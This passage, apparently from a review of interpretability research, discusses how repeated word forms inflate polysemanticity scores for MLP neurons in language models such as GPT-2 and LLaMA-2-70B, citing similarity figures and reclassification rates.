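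A language model's tolerance to damage is poor evidence that it has redundancy or was trained with dropout. To link this tolerance to polysemantic neurons, researchers would have to show which neurons take over after the damage and what else those neurons respond to.

### Repeated words in polysemanticity scores

Comparisons between language models must also account for words with several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* measured how similar MLP activations were for pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. In all nine models tested, which had 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations than different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 when only the word was shared and 0.076 when only the meaning was shared.

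A standard score marked some GPT-2 neurons as polysemantic, but about 57 percent of the input pairs that activated these neurons shared a word form. That figure applies only to a test set of words with several meanings, so it does not mean that 57 percent of the marked neurons are false alarms. Correcting for word form reclassified 6.5 percent of the marked neurons in one middle layer and 10.4 percent on average across layers. The paper treats the reclassified share as a lower bound because the correction considered only the 50 neurons most specific to each word.

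The influence of word form was strongest in GPT-2's early layers. Changing dropout or normalization could alter how early a model separates a word's senses. This would change the polysemanticity score of a given layer even if the layer's neurons represented the same number of features.
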